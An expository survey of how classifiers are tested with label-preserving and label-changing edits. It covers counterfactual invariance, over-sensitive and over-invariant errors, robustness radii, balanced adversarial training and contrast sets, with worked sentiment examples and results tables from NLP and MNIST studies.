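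The adjective-only rule is the most realistic of the bad predictors. When "the pizza is great" becomes "the pizza is awful", its prediction correctly changes from "positive" to "negative". Its prediction changes the same way when "the pizza isn't great" becomes "the pizza isn't awful", but the correct label changes from "negative" to "positive". The rule responds to all four adjective edits but gets only two of the pairs right. It ignores the copula, so it gets one sentence right and one wrong in every copula pair.

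The adjective-only rule is 50% accurate only because half of the eight sentences contain negation. If one sentence in ten did, the rule would be 90% accurate. A tester who drew anchors from this data and edited only adjectives would find both answers right in nine pairs out of ten, and could easily miss that the rule ignores negation. The rule would still score zero on copula edits, however rare negation was, because every copula pair contains one sentence with "isn't", which the rule gets wrong.

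Real datasets come close to this. *An Analysis of Negation in Natural Language Understanding Corpora* (Hossain, Chinnappa and Blanco, 2022) examined eight datasets covering six tasks. The datasets contained little negation compared with general-purpose English, and a reader could often ignore it and still find the right answer. Models trained on them did substantially worse on examples with negation, especially when the negation affected the answer.

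Ribeiro and colleagues found a similar gap in BERT and RoBERTa after fine-tuning them on sentences from film reviews. BERT was 91.5% accurate and RoBERTa 93.9% on the 18% of validation sentences that contained negation. But on simple sentences such as "I thought the plane would be awful, but it wasn't", BERT failed 84.8% of the time and RoBERTa 7.2%. When neutral words separated the negation from a positive adjective, the failure rates were 74.0% and 30.2%. These test sentences were about airlines instead of films, which may explain part of the gap. Still, accuracy on the negated sentences a dataset happens to contain is weak evidence of whether a model understands negation.

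### Why average effects are not enough

A perhaps simpler approach is to compare a feature's average effect on the label with its average effect on the prediction. *Controlling Learned Effects to Reduce Spurious Correlations in Text Classifiers* (2023) proposes a training method that estimates the effect on the label, then penalises the classifier if the feature's average effect on its predictions is different. The target effect is zero for irrelevant features and nonzero for others, so the method covers features that a model should use as well as those it should ignore.

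Average effects can cancel out. With labels of 1 for positive and 0 for negative, changing "awful" to "great" in the eight sentences raises the label by 1 after "is" and lowers it by 1 after "isn't", so the average effect is 0. The copula's average effect is 0 for the same reason, and the noun's is 0 because the noun never affects the label. The constant and the reversed rule both match all three averages exactly. The paper adds its penalty to an ordinary prediction loss, which would favour the correct rule over both of them. But as a test of a finished model, matching averages would be no better than invariance. The joint definition avoids the cancellation because it applies to each edit separately.

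### Features that are needed but not enough

The copula also shows why a tester shouldn't demand invariance to every feature that people call spurious. An invariance test on the copula in the eight sentences would pass the constant on all four pairs and fail the correct rule on all four. A tester might still want a model to ignore negation words because they are a shortcut to "contradiction" in MNLI's sentence pairs.

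Joshi and colleagues trace the difficulty to necessity, the chance that changing a feature would change the label. In the eight sentences, the necessity of the noun is 0 and that of the copula and the adjective is 1. To estimate necessity for real text, they masked a feature in randomly chosen examples, had a language model fill the gap with something else, and labelled the results themselves. The estimates were 0.8 for negation, 0.7 for lexical overlap (how many words of the second sentence also appear in the first) and 0 for punctuation. They used only 20 examples, so the first two figures are rough, but both are clearly higher than the figure for punctuation.

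Invariance is the right requirement for punctuation. For negation, the test should detect models that treat the negating word as enough to decide the label. A copula-only rule, which outputs "negative" whenever the input contains "isn't", has this fault. Changing the copula is a poor way to expose it, because the rule's output changes every time, as a good model's would, and the rule gets half of the pairs right. Keeping "isn't" and changing the word next to it is a better test. When "the pizza isn't great" becomes "the pizza isn't awful", the correct label changes from negative to positive, but the copula-only rule still outputs "negative".

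Sufficiency, the other probability that Joshi and colleagues use, covers only examples that lack both the feature and the label. Among the eight sentences, the only ones that lack both "isn't" and a negative label are those with "is great", and adding "isn't" always makes them negative. The sufficiency of "isn't" is therefore 1, even though half of the sentences that contain it are positive. In real text, adding "not" to "she sings" does not make it contradict "the woman was happy", so the sufficiency of negation for "contradiction" is below 1. Sufficiency is a rough guide for natural language, but a high value doesn't guarantee that a model can rely on the word alone.

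Changing the context brings in new features that the model may not handle well. Joshi and colleagues tested models on sentence pairs with high lexical overlap in which the second sentence does not follow from the first. On such pairs from MNLI, BERT was 82.5% accurate and RoBERTa 93.6%. On pairs from HANS, a dataset built to test reliance on overlap, they were 12.9% and 56.2% accurate. The HANS pairs use constructions that are rare in MNLI, such as "The senators were helped by the managers". A model could fail on them because it relies on overlap or because it handles the passive poorly. A tester may therefore need several different label-changing edits to find the cause of an error.

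In another experiment, they enforced invariance to individual features by gradually erasing information about each one from RoBERTa's internal representation of the input. As they erased lexical overlap, a needed feature, accuracy fell sharply on the examples where overlap was misleading. Erasing punctuation made no significant difference.

### Correctness under another name

The joint definition has a theoretical weakness because it may only restate correctness. Suppose that K(x) and C(x) together contain every input other than x, and that the oracle doesn't give every input the same label. Then every input has at least one label-changing edit, so the sensitivity condition requires f(x) = O(x) for every x. Even when K(x) and C(x) are short lists, a model that satisfies the definition at an anchor x is correct on every input in them, as long as C(x) isn't empty.

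This is true. The definition is valuable because of how it selects and groups the inputs, not because it sets a new standard of good behaviour. The constant, the noun-only rule and the adjective-only rule all score 50% on the eight sentences, but each has a different row in the table. If one sentence in ten contains negation, a developer who measures the accuracy of an adjective-only model will learn that 10% of its answers are wrong. The edits would be much more useful for fixing the model, because they would show that it ignores the noun, as it should, and fails every time the copula changes.

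The conditions also require different amounts of knowledge. To check invariance, a tester has to know that an edit preserves the label, but not what the label is. If a classifier outputs "positive" for a tweet about flying to Cuba and "negative" when "Canada" replaces "Cuba", at least one answer is wrong. An output that stays the same after a label-changing edit also proves an error, since the two inputs have different correct labels. Comparing outputs can therefore prove that a model has made a mistake without any labels, but the tester needs the oracle to prove that it hasn't, as the reversed rule shows.

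### When several words support the same label

Editing a single word sometimes leaves the label unchanged because other words support the same label. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations via Counterfactual Contrastive Learning* (Cheng, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) gives the example "This movie is excellent and marvelous", which stays positive when "excellent" is replaced with a neutral word. The paper also estimates the average effect of sentiment words on the label in Kindle book reviews. For positive words, the effect was 0.547 when the rest of the review contained equal numbers of positive and negative words, but 0.239 when it contained three more positive words than negative ones. The effect of negative words shrank from −0.493 to −0.207 in the corresponding case.

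Philosophers call this overdetermination. *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (2024) argues that it is a general problem for research that explains neural networks by changing one thing at a time, because this method systematically misses causes that occur together.

The joint definition gives the right result here. Changing "excellent" to "long" leaves the label positive, so the edit belongs in K(x), and a good model should not respond. But a model that doesn't respond may still rely on the word. A model that uses both words will respond to neither single edit, so on those edits it behaves exactly like a constant model.

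Editing the words together as well as separately fixes this. Replacing both words gives "This movie is long and tedious", which is negative, so a model that always outputs "positive" will now fail. A model that reads only "excellent" or only "marvelous" will fail when the tester replaces that word alone, because it will stop outputting "positive" while the sentence is still positive. But the number of possible edits grows quickly, from three for two words to 1,023 for ten. A tester can instead choose anchors with a single sentiment word, like the eight sentences, but these are simpler than most reviews.

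Cheng and colleagues try to solve the problem by estimating necessity and sufficiency instead of the average effect. Suppose a review has a 99% chance of being positive with "excellent" and a 95% chance without it, so the average effect is only 0.04. By their formulas, necessity is 0.04/0.99, or about 4%, because the review would almost certainly have been positive anyway. Sufficiency is 0.04/0.05, or 80%, because "excellent" would turn most of the 5% of reviews that would otherwise have been negative into positive ones. A measure that includes sufficiency can therefore detect a word that has a small average effect.

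These formulas assume that a word pushes sentiment in only one direction, whatever the context. Negation violates this assumption, which Cheng and colleagues consider mild. "Excellent" makes a sentence more negative after "isn't", and "isn't" can push sentiment either way depending on the adjective. The violations may not matter much in practice when negation is rare. Cheng and colleagues' method trains a classifier to depend on the words with the highest scores, and it improved BERT's accuracy on unfamiliar kinds of review by 1.4 to 3.1 percentage points. It could not handle the eight sentences, because the average effect of every word there is zero, which leaves the method no direction to start from.

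### Who decides which edits change the label

The definition takes K(x) and C(x) as given, but someone has to write these lists, and Eisenstein's point about needing knowledge of the task applies here too. He also describes a case where his formal criteria don't help. Changing either the adjective or the copula flips the sentiment label, so counterfactual invariance treats them alike, even though it may seem preferable for a model to associate sentiment with the adjective and not with the copula, which only reverses the adjective's meaning. The joint definition also treats them alike, because both edits belong in C(x).

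A simple rule can sometimes replace human judgment. *Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Text Classification via Automatically Generated Counterfactuals* (2020) replaces the words that determine a review's sentiment with their antonyms and assigns the opposite label. This takes little effort, but some of the resulting labels will be wrong, and a person or a classifier must still decide which words determine the sentiment. In a book review, for example, the method counts "boring" as such a word but not "free".

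In other cases, people disagree about what the correct answer should be. The work on controlling learned effects allows for a feature that affects the label in the data but that a developer wants the model to ignore for fairness reasons. The developer then sets the feature's target effect to zero. In the joint definition, this moves an edit to that feature from C(x) to K(x), because the oracle now records how people should label the data instead of how they do.

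Demir, Shen and colleagues (2026) had to make many such decisions in *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance*. They built about 2,500 pairs of language model prompts that differ only in a person's race or gender. A user's gender should not affect help with a spreadsheet but may well affect advice on medical screening. Domain experts helped develop a policy for sorting the pairs into three groups. In "invariant" pairs, both prompts should receive the same response. In "dependent" pairs, the response needs the demographic information, and the label must state specifically what should differ. In "agnostic" pairs, either kind of response is acceptable.

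When the output is free text, experts also have to judge what counts as f(x′) = f(x). Requiring identical text is too strict, because two responses can give the same advice with different words and pronouns. Demir and colleagues instead require the two prompts to produce roughly the same distribution of conclusions, recommendations, assumptions, supporting information and tone. There is no general formula for extracting these from a response, so they use three language models as judges. This test doesn't measure helpfulness, so they measure it separately. They describe the model they started from as "invariant and unhelpful", which makes it the closest free-text equivalent of a constant predictor.

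They call their labels "contestable normative claims", and they plan to release the prompt pairs without the scoring rubrics to avoid presenting the labels as ground truth. The description also fits K(x) and C(x) whenever the right answer depends partly on values. The definition can't settle disputes about values, but it makes them specific, because two people who disagree about a model can look for the edit that one would put in K(x) and the other in C(x). Edits they can't agree on can go in the agnostic group, which makes the test less controversial but leaves more behaviour untested.

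## How training against one error can increase the other

A model that answers correctly on an anchor can make two opposite errors after an edit. It makes an over-sensitive error when it changes its prediction even though the edit preserves the label, such as calling "the pizza is great" positive but "the sushi is great" negative. It makes an over-invariant error when it keeps its prediction even though the edit changes the label, such as calling both "the pizza is great" and "the pizza is awful" positive.

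Researchers have used several pairs of names for these errors. Niu and Bansal (2018), in *Adversarial Over-Sensitivity and Over-Stability Strategies for Dialogue Models*, used over-sensitivity and over-stability. Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018), in *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*, distinguished perturbation-based from invariance-based adversarial examples (inputs designed to make a model fail). Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, replaced "perturbation-based" with "sensitivity-based". Chen, Ji and Evans (2022), in *Balanced Adversarial Training*, chose "fickle" and "obstinate" to avoid confusion. The older names are confusing because a sensitivity-based error violates the joint definition's invariance condition, and an invariance-based error violates its sensitivity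 condition.

| | Over-sensitive error | Over-invariant error |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | O(x′) = O(x) | O(x′) ≠ O(x) |
| Prediction | f(x′) ≠ f(x) | f(x′) = f(x) |
| Violated condition | Invariance | Sensitivity |
| Niu and Bansal | Over-sensitivity | Over-stability |
| Jacobsen and colleagues | Perturbation-based | Invariance-based |
| Tramèr and colleagues | Sensitivity-based | Invariance-based |
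| Chen and colleagues | Fickle | Obstinate |

A change to a wrong new answer, which is possible with three or more labels, is neither error.

The same wrong answer can count as either error, depending on the anchor. The adjective-only rule wrongly outputs "positive" for "the pizza isn't great". If the anchor is "the pizza is great", the correct answer has changed but the prediction hasn't, so the error is over-invariance. If the anchor is "the pizza is awful", the edit changes both the copula and the adjective, which leaves the correct answer negative. The prediction has changed to positive, so the error is over-sensitivity. Jacobsen and colleagues make this point for edits of any size.

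The distinction is more useful when edits have to be small. Tramèr and colleagues point out that finding an over-invariant error is trivial without a size limit. An attacker could "edit" a picture of an 8 into any picture of another digit that the classifier already mistakes for an 8.

### Early evidence of over-invariant errors

Researchers studying adversarial examples had mostly looked for over-sensitive errors. Jacobsen and colleagues looked for the opposite error, using an image classifier that can run backwards. The network turns an image into scores for the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, a standard image dataset, plus a large remainder that it does not use for classification. They combined the scores from one image with the remainder from another and ran the network in reverse. The resulting image looked like the second one, but the network gave it exactly the same class probabilities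 as the first.

The network's error rate on ImageNet was 29.5%, about the same as the 30.4% of ResNet-18, a common design, so the result wasn't due to a bad classifier. A search-based version of the attack also worked on ResNet-152, an ordinary network that cannot be run backwards.

They blame the usual training loss, which rewards a network for predicting the label but not for using every feature that bears on it. To demonstrate this, they added a shortcut to MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits. In one version, the position of a single pixel at the edge of the image indicated the digit. A ResNet made no errors on the training data, but its error rate was 73.8% when the pixel was absent. In another version, each digit had its own background texture, and the error rate was 87.8% when the textures were random.

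Removing the pixel does not change which digit the image shows, so by the definitions above, a changed answer is an over-sensitive error. Jacobsen and colleagues treat it as a symptom of excessive invariance because a network that uses the pixel doesn't need to use the digit's shape. Both descriptions seem right, since a model that relies on a shortcut responds too much to the shortcut and too little to the features it should use instead.

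To address this, they trained a second classifier to predict the label from the unused remainder, while training the main network to make that classifier fail. This pushes information about the label into the scores. On the reversible network, it reduced the error rate without the pixel from 57.1% to 34.7%. The error rate with random textures fell from 73.7% to 60.0%, so the network still got most of the textured digits wrong.

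Niu and Bansal tested both errors in dialogue models trained on technical support chats about the Ubuntu operating system. Their "Should-Not-Change" edits included paraphrases, swapped neighbouring words and grammatical mistakes. Their "Should-Change" edits added a negation or replaced a word with its antonym, such as changing "install" to "uninstall" in "You need to install Ubuntu". They scored each model reply by how well its technical verbs and nouns matched those in the human reply to the original message.

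If a model handles negation correctly, adding it to a message should make the model's reply differ from the original one and lower the score. The model VHRED had a verb score of 5.94 out of 100 on the original messages and 6.06 on the negated ones, which is not a significant difference. Automatically paraphrasing the messages, which should have made no difference, lowered the score to 4.25. So the model was sensitive to rewording but not to negation, although its scores were so low that few of its replies closely matched the human ones even on the original messages.

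Training against the two errors required different methods. For a paraphrase, the original reply is still correct, so Niu and Bansal simply added the paraphrased message and the original reply to the training data. For a negated message, they knew only that the original reply was now wrong. They therefore added a penalty that compares the probability P of the original reply t after the original message s and after the edited message a:

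penalty = max(0, 0.1 + log P(t | a) − log P(t | s))

The penalty is zero once the original reply is sufficiently less likely after the edited message. With this penalty, the verb score on negated messages fell to 5.01, as intended, and the score on ordinary messages was 6.07. The method teaches the model to change its reply but not what to say instead.

Chen and colleagues mention two other early studies of over-invariant errors. In 2018, Feng and colleagues deleted words from an input until the text looked like nonsense to people, but the model still made the same prediction with high confidence. In 2020, Welbl and colleagues tested reading comprehension models with edits based on parts of speech and named entities, and called the failure "undersensitivity".

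### Why no radius prevents both errors

To defend against over-sensitive errors, developers usually choose a radius ε and train the model to keep its answer for every input within ε of the anchor, assuming that such small edits preserve the label. Taken to the extreme, this produces a model that gives the same answer for every input, as Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues note in *Exploiting Excessive Invariance Caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (2019).

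A less extreme example in the same paper is a digit classifier that first turns every pixel black or white, depending on whether its brightness is above 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. This makes the classifier very robust to small changes in brightness. But a person can see strokes that are too faint to survive this step. Adding such strokes can turn a 1 into a 4 for a human reader, while the classifier still works from the same black-and-white image as before.

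Tramèr and colleagues explain the general mechanism with the smallest class-changing distance, which is the size of the smallest edit that gives the anchor a different correct label:

ε*(x) = min{ ‖Δ‖ : O(x + Δ) is a valid label other than O(x) }

Suppose a developer trains a model to give the same answer on every input within a chosen radius of an anchor x. Let x₂ be the closest input to x with a different label, at distance ε*(x), and let x₁ be an input that has the same label as x but is farther away than x₂. If the radius is smaller than ε*(x), the training does not cover x₁, and the model may wrongly change its answer there. If the radius is larger than ε*(x), it includes x₂, so a model that is right on x and gives the same answer throughout the radius must be wrong on x₂. Choosing a separate radius for each anchor wouldn't help, because x₁ and x₂ are both edits of the same anchor.

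The eight pizza and sushi sentences show this if distance is the number of changed words. Changing one word of "the pizza is great" can give "the pizza is awful", which is negative, while changing three can give "the sushi isn't awful", which is positive. A model that must give the same answer for every sentence within a radius of one word of "the pizza is great" has to call "the pizza is awful" positive. With a smaller radius, the requirement covers no edits, not even replacing "pizza" with "sushi".

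Images have the same problem. Tramèr and colleagues replaced a goldfinch in an ImageNet photograph with a pineapple, and separately added random noise to the original. Both edited images were a Euclidean distance of 19 from the original, but the noise was imperceptible. A model that gives the same output for every edit of that size will still classify the noisy image as a goldfinch, but will also classify the pineapple as one.

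Too large a radius forces over-invariant errors. If the radius is too small, over-sensitive errors are possible, but a model could still avoid them by learning the task well. The argument is therefore about what a distance can guarantee. It does not show that every model must make one error or the other, since a model that always agreed with the oracle would make neither.

### Finding a better distance

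A natural response is to look for a distance that agrees with human judgment. Tramèr and colleagues call a distance aligned with the oracle if every input is closer to all inputs with the same label than to any input with a different label. They prove in their Lemma 4 that constructing such a distance is as hard as solving the classification task.

Given an aligned distance, we can build a perfect classifier by storing one labelled example of each class and giving any new input the label of the nearest stored example. By the definition of alignment, the nearest stored example is always the one from the correct class, so ten labelled images would be enough to classify every handwritten digit. Conversely, given a perfect classifier f, we can define an aligned distance that is 0 between two inputs if f gives them the same label and 1 otherwise.

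Developers can't expect to find a perfectly aligned distance and then use it to train a classifier, but most tests don't need one. A tester can know that a slight rotation preserves a digit, or that swapping the noun preserves the sentiment, without knowing how to rank every pair of inputs by distance. The joint definition needs only this kind of knowledge because it uses lists of edits rather than a radius.

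Even with small, well-chosen edits, a test for one error can miss failures that a test for the other finds. Jacobsen and colleagues show this with a classifier trained to identify which of two concentric spheres a point is on. The spheres are in 500 dimensions and have radii 1 and 1.3. The classifier computes the point's distance from the centre using only 490 of the 500 coordinates, but it is still almost 100% accurate on ordinary test points.

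An attacker can move a point around the outer sphere until much of its length is in the ignored coordinates. Its measured length drops and the classifier labels it "inner", an over-sensitive error. An attacker can also take a point on the inner sphere and add length only in the ignored coordinates until it reaches the outer sphere. The classifier still labels it "inner", an over-invariant error. Neither attack works when it starts from the other sphere. A point that stays on the inner sphere never has a measured length above 1, so the classifier never labels it "outer", and a test using only label-preserving edits of inner points would find no errors.

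### The MNIST experiment

Tramèr and colleagues tested their argument on MNIST because it was the only image dataset on which models had become robust over large distances. They took 100 test images and automatically nudged each one towards a similar-looking image of a different digit, staying within the radius the defences used. They also edited 50 images by hand. Forty people labelled the images, and the researchers counted an edit as successful if at least 70% of them agreed on a new digit.

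When each pixel's brightness could change by up to 0.4, the automatic edits succeeded on 37% of images and the handmade ones on 88%. So the 0.4 limit, which researchers had treated as safe, allowed many edits that changed the digit for human readers. At a limit of 0.3, the success rates were 21% and 26%. A third attack changed about 25 pixels by any amount and succeeded on 55% of images.

One defence, by Zhang and colleagues, came with a proof that it would give the original label on at least 87% of test images after any edit within 0.4. On the 100 automatic edits, it kept the original label 96% of the time but agreed with people only 63% of the time (the paper's introduction gives 60%). On the handmade edits, it agreed with people 12% of the time, about as often as random guessing among ten digits would. The proof is correct, but its guarantee also covers edits that change the label people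 would give.

The full results cover six other models. In each cell of the table below, the first figure is the share of images on which a model keeps the original label under a standard attack. The second is the share of images relabelled by people on which the model agrees with them.

| Model | About 25 pixels changed | Every pixel by up to 0.3 | Every pixel by up to 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 0% / 80% | 0% / 33% | 0% / 51% |
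| ℓ0 Sparse | 45% / 38% | 8% / 19% | 0% / 27% |
| Binary-ABS | 63% / 47% | 77% / 0% | 60% / 8% |
| ABS | 43% / 58% | 8% / 14% | 0% / 18% |
| ℓ∞ PGD | 0% / 56% | 92% / 0% | 7% / 16% |
| ℓ2 PGD | 40% / 27% | 1% / 5% | 0% / 19% |

The undefended model's labels match people's most often in every column, although it has no resistance to the standard attack. The two models that best resist changes of up to 0.3, Binary-ABS and ℓ∞ PGD, never match people's labels for the relabelled images at that radius. Matches are more common at 0.4 because a larger edit is more likely to change a model's label too.

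The defended models follow this pattern less closely. ℓ2 PGD keeps the original label only 1% of the time at 0.3, yet agrees with people on only 5% of the relabelled images, so something other than keeping the original label must explain its low agreement. The percentages are also based on few images, since only 21 of the 100 automatic edits succeeded at 0.3.

In a more controlled comparison, Tramèr and colleagues trained the same network repeatedly, changing only the radius, and found that a larger radius led to more over-invariant errors. Even models trained with a radius below 0.1 made more of these errors than an undefended model. This does not follow from the geometric argument, because an edit that small would rarely change the digit. Excessive invariance apparently extends beyond the radius used in training, so choosing a small radius reduces the problem without removing it.

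Such models do well on ordinary test images because the MNIST test set contains only clean, centred digits, not edited ones. MNIST also contains shortcuts that are hard to disturb. For instance, the number of bright pixels is a fairly good clue to an 8, and an edit of 0.4 may not disturb it.

A simplified version of the paper's toy example shows why robust training can favour a shortcut. The correct label is the sign of x₁, which is always +½ or −½. Another feature, x₂, is +1 or −1 and has the same sign as x₁ in 95% of the examples. An attacker who can change each feature by up to 0.99 can flip the sign of x₁ but not that of x₂. Measured against the original labels, a model that uses only x₂ keeps its 95% accuracy under attack and looks much better than one that uses x₁. But flipping the sign of x₁ also changes the correct label, and the prediction of the model that uses only x₂ stays the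 same.

Adding edits known to preserve the label to training helps somewhat. When Tramèr and colleagues also rotated and shifted the training images, models agreed with people more often, but the models trained against large changes in brightness still agreed with people less often than the undefended model did.

### Synonyms and antonyms

Chen and colleagues looked for the same effect in text. Their label-preserving edits replaced words with synonyms, and their label-changing edits replaced one word with an antonym. They fine-tuned BERT and RoBERTa on MNLI, then measured how often an attacker could find a synonym edit that changed a correct prediction, and how often it could find an antonym edit that didn't. On the examples a constant predictor gets right, the synonym attack would succeed 0% of the time and the antonym attack 100%.

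They compared ordinary training with several defences. SAFER replaces words with random synonyms throughout training, and A2T is a more traditional form of adversarial training. Both use only edits that preserve the label. Their own method, Balanced Adversarial Training (BAT), also uses edits that change the label, and it has a pairwise and a triplet version. Lower figures are better in every column.

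| Training | BERT, synonym attack | BERT, antonym attack | RoBERTa, synonym attack | RoBERTa, antonym attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 36.6% | 57.5% | 30.9% | 55.9% |
| A2T | 21.7% | 56.5% | 19.8% | 56.8% |
| SAFER | 10.6% | 63.3% | 10.0% | 67.2% |
| BAT-Pairwise | 26.7% | 35.5% | 27.3% | 38.7% |
| BAT-Triplet | 25.7% | 34.3% | 27.5% | 33.0% |

SAFER made both models much more resistant to synonym attacks but more vulnerable to antonym attacks. In that sense it moved them towards a constant predictor, although BERT's accuracy on ordinary examples barely changed, at 83.8% compared with 84.0%. A developer who checked only accuracy and synonym attacks would have seen a clear improvement. A2T improved resistance to synonym attacks by less and hardly changed vulnerability to antonym attacks.

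Imperfect synonyms may explain part of SAFER's side effect. The method replaces words with others that have similar embeddings (the lists of numbers that represent words), but words with similar embeddings can differ in meaning. Chen and colleagues give the example of changing "the whole race of human kind" to "the whole competition of human kind". Whenever such a replacement changes the correct label, the training teaches the model to ignore an edit it should respond to.

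BAT tries to correct the distances inside the model. Let d be the distance between the model's internal representations of two texts, x_s the anchor with synonyms and x_a the anchor with an antonym. The triplet version adds this penalty to the ordinary prediction loss:

penalty = λ · max(0, d(x, x_s) + m − d(x, x_a))

The weight λ scales the penalty, which is zero only if the antonym version is farther from the anchor than the synonym version by at least the margin m. Chen and colleagues found that a margin of 1 worked best, with distances between 0 and 1. If the synonym version is at distance 0.2 and the antonym version at 0.3, the penalty before weighting is 0.9. Changing these distances to 0.1 and 0.8 reduces it to 0.3. The pairwise penalty separately penalises the synonym distance and the shortfall in the antonym distance.

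The antonym figures need some caution, because substituting an antonym doesn't always change the correct label. In one of the paper's examples, a text says that the weather is great and "we should go out and have fun". Changing "great" to "bad" doesn't affect whether the text implies that "we should have some outdoor activities". Chen and colleagues left out MNLI's "neutral" examples, whose labels an antonym is less likely to change, and judged that the remaining edits changed the meaning most of the time. When an edit leaves the correct label unchanged, the attack counts as a success even if the model is right to keep its answer, so a perfect model might have an attack success rate above 0%. BAT also trains on the same kind of substitution that the attack uses, so its improvement is weaker evidence about other label-changing edits.

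### Whether the trade-off is inherent

The results suggest that the trade-off depends heavily on which edits a developer trains on and is not inevitable. BAT reduced both errors compared with ordinary training. Even A2T reduced both for BERT on spotting duplicate Quora questions. The success rate of synonym attacks fell from 21.2% to 14.7% and that of antonym attacks from 44.9% to 36.3%, although A2T did not train on antonyms. When Chen and colleagues added or removed negation instead of using antonyms, SAFER's side effect appeared on the Quora questions but was not significant on MNLI.

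Some tradeoff remains in practice. Synonym attacks succeeded 25.7% of the time against BERT trained with BAT-Triplet, compared with 10.6% with SAFER, and Chen and colleagues list this as a limitation. In the pairwise version, giving more weight to synonyms made antonym attacks more successful, and giving more weight to antonyms made synonym attacks slightly more successful. No method in the table is best on both attacks. All these experiments used small digit classifiers or BERT-era language models, so the numbers are dated, but the argument about distances does not depend on the model.

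*On the Existence of Consistent Adversarial Attacks in High-Dimensional Linear Classification* (Vilucchio, Zdeborová and Loureiro, 2026) separates the two kinds of edit exactly for linear classifiers. It assumes that the correct label depends on a score w*·x, a weighted sum of the input's features. The model predicts from the sign of ŵ·x, where ŵ is its learned weights. A consistent attack changes the model's prediction but leaves the true score unchanged. An inconsistent attack changes both, and because the prediction changes, it is not an over-invariant error.

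A consistent attack can only exploit the part of ŵ that is perpendicular to w*, written ŵ⊥. With ordinary straight-line distance, one of size at most ε exists if and only if

ε‖ŵ⊥‖ ≥ |ŵ·x|

If the attacker may also change the true score, the full length ‖ŵ‖ replaces ‖ŵ⊥‖. Suppose w* points along the first axis and ŵ is (0.8, 0.6), so ‖ŵ‖ = 1 and ‖ŵ⊥‖ = 0.6. For an input with ŵ·x = 0.3, the smallest successful attack has size 0.3 if it is unrestricted and 0.5 if it must be consistent. The usual measure of robustness counts both as failures. Keeping the true score fixed is a stricter requirement than preserving the label, so the error rate under consistent attacks is a lower bound on vulnerability to label-preserving edits. The usual measure is an upper bound.

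More training data helps by bringing ŵ closer to the direction of w*. In the theory, errors under consistent attacks fall faster with more data than errors on the usual measure do, but under the paper's assumptions a finite amount of data per dimension never aligns the two vectors exactly. If they aligned, ŵ⊥ would be zero and no consistent attack of any size would exist. In a version without label noise, the aligned model would be perfect, yet its error on the usual measure would still be above zero, because an edit that crosses the model's boundary also crosses the true one. Bringing that error to zero would require making the model ignore edits that change the correct label.

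## How contrast sets are built and what they found

Testers usually ask people to choose the edits, because a distance that always separated label-preserving from label-changing edits would be as hard to construct as a perfect classifier. Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020) turned this into a standard procedure in *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets* and applied it to ten language datasets. They wanted to fill what they call systematic gaps in test data. In SNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs similar to MNLI, the words "sleeping", "tv" and "cat" almost never appear in pairs where the second sentence follows from the first. The training and test data share this gap, so a model can use the words as a shortcut without losing test accuracy.

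### Editing test examples by hand

The procedure starts with a list of the phenomena that a dataset should test, which might be verb tense and words like "before" for a dataset about the order of events. Experts, preferably the people who built the dataset, then take examples from its test set, called anchors, and make small edits based on the list. Most of these edits change the correct answer. An anchor and its edited versions form a contrast set. A model's contrast consistency is the share of sets in which it answers every member correctly.

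Formally, a contrast set is a sample of inputs within a distance ε of the anchor, together with their correct labels. Gardner and colleagues leave the distance undefined and rely on experts to judge what counts as a small but meaningful change. They also advise editors not to look at a model's predictions while editing, because editing until a particular model fails produces examples that reflect that model's quirks and may not show how other models behave.

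In MATRES, one of the ten datasets, the task is to decide which of two events in a news story happened first. One anchor reads "Colonel Collins followed a normal progression once she was picked as a NASA astronaut", so she was picked first. Replacing "once" with "before" reverses the order. The experts also moved the clause about her being picked to the front of the sentence, which preserves the label. The table shows how two simple rules would perform on all three versions.

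| Version | What happened first | Rule: the event mentioned first happened first | Rule: "picked" always comes before "followed" |
|---|---|---|---|
| "followed … once she was picked" (anchor) | Picked | Wrong | Right |
| "Once Colonel Collins was picked … she followed" | Picked | Right | Right |
| "followed … before she was picked" | Followed | Right | Wrong |

Each rule gets two of the three versions right, so neither gets the whole set right. The rule based on order of mention is a realistic shortcut because in DROP, a dataset of questions that require arithmetic, sorting or counting, questions about event order typically follow the order of the paragraph.

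Gardner and colleagues want edits to be small so that they keep the anchor's artifacts, the accidental clues to the label that come from how people collected the data. Changing "once" to "before", for example, leaves both verbs where they were. If a model's prediction depends only on an artifact, it stays the same when an edit changes the correct label but keeps the artifact. Such a model, if it is right on 90% of anchors, can be right on at most 10% of the edited versions. Someone writing a new example from scratch would probably use words that usually go with the new label, and the shortcut would work again.

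For most datasets, an edit took one to three minutes, or 17 to 50 hours for 1,000 edits. Two people spent about 25 hours making and checking the 401 edited examples for MATRES, or just under four minutes per example. Parsing was the slowest, at 10 to 15 minutes per edit, because few sentences allowed the right kind of change and the editor had to redo part of the grammatical analysis after each one.

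### Results on ten datasets

Gardner and colleagues tested a model at or near the state of the art on each dataset. Most scores in the table are percentages of correct answers. The first two scores for DROP and Quoref are F1 scores, which give partial credit for answers that overlap with the correct one.

| Dataset | Task | Original test | Edited examples | Contrast consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
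| NLVR2 | Is a sentence true of two photographs? | 76.4 | 61.1 | 30.1 |
| IMDb | Sentiment of film reviews | 93.8 | 84.2 | 77.8 |
| MATRES | Order of two events | 73.2 | 63.3 | 40.6 |
| UD English | Attachment of prepositional phrases | 64.7 | 46.0 | 17.3 |
| PERSPECTRUM | Is an argument for or against a claim? | 90.3 | 85.7 | 78.8 |
| DROP | Reasoning about numbers in a paragraph | 79.9 | 54.2 | 39.0 |
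| Quoref | Working out who or what a phrase refers to | 70.5 | 55.4 | 29.9 |
| ROPES | Applying a cause and effect to a new situation | 47.7 | 32.5 | 17.6 |
| BoolQ | Yes-or-no questions about a passage | 86.1 | 71.1 | 59.0 |
| MC-TACO | Typical timing of events | 38.0 | 14.0 | 8.0 |

Scores fell on every dataset, but the declines are not comparable across rows because the models, the edits and the number of edits per anchor differ. The declines were fairly small for the film review and argument models and largest on DROP, at 25.7 points.

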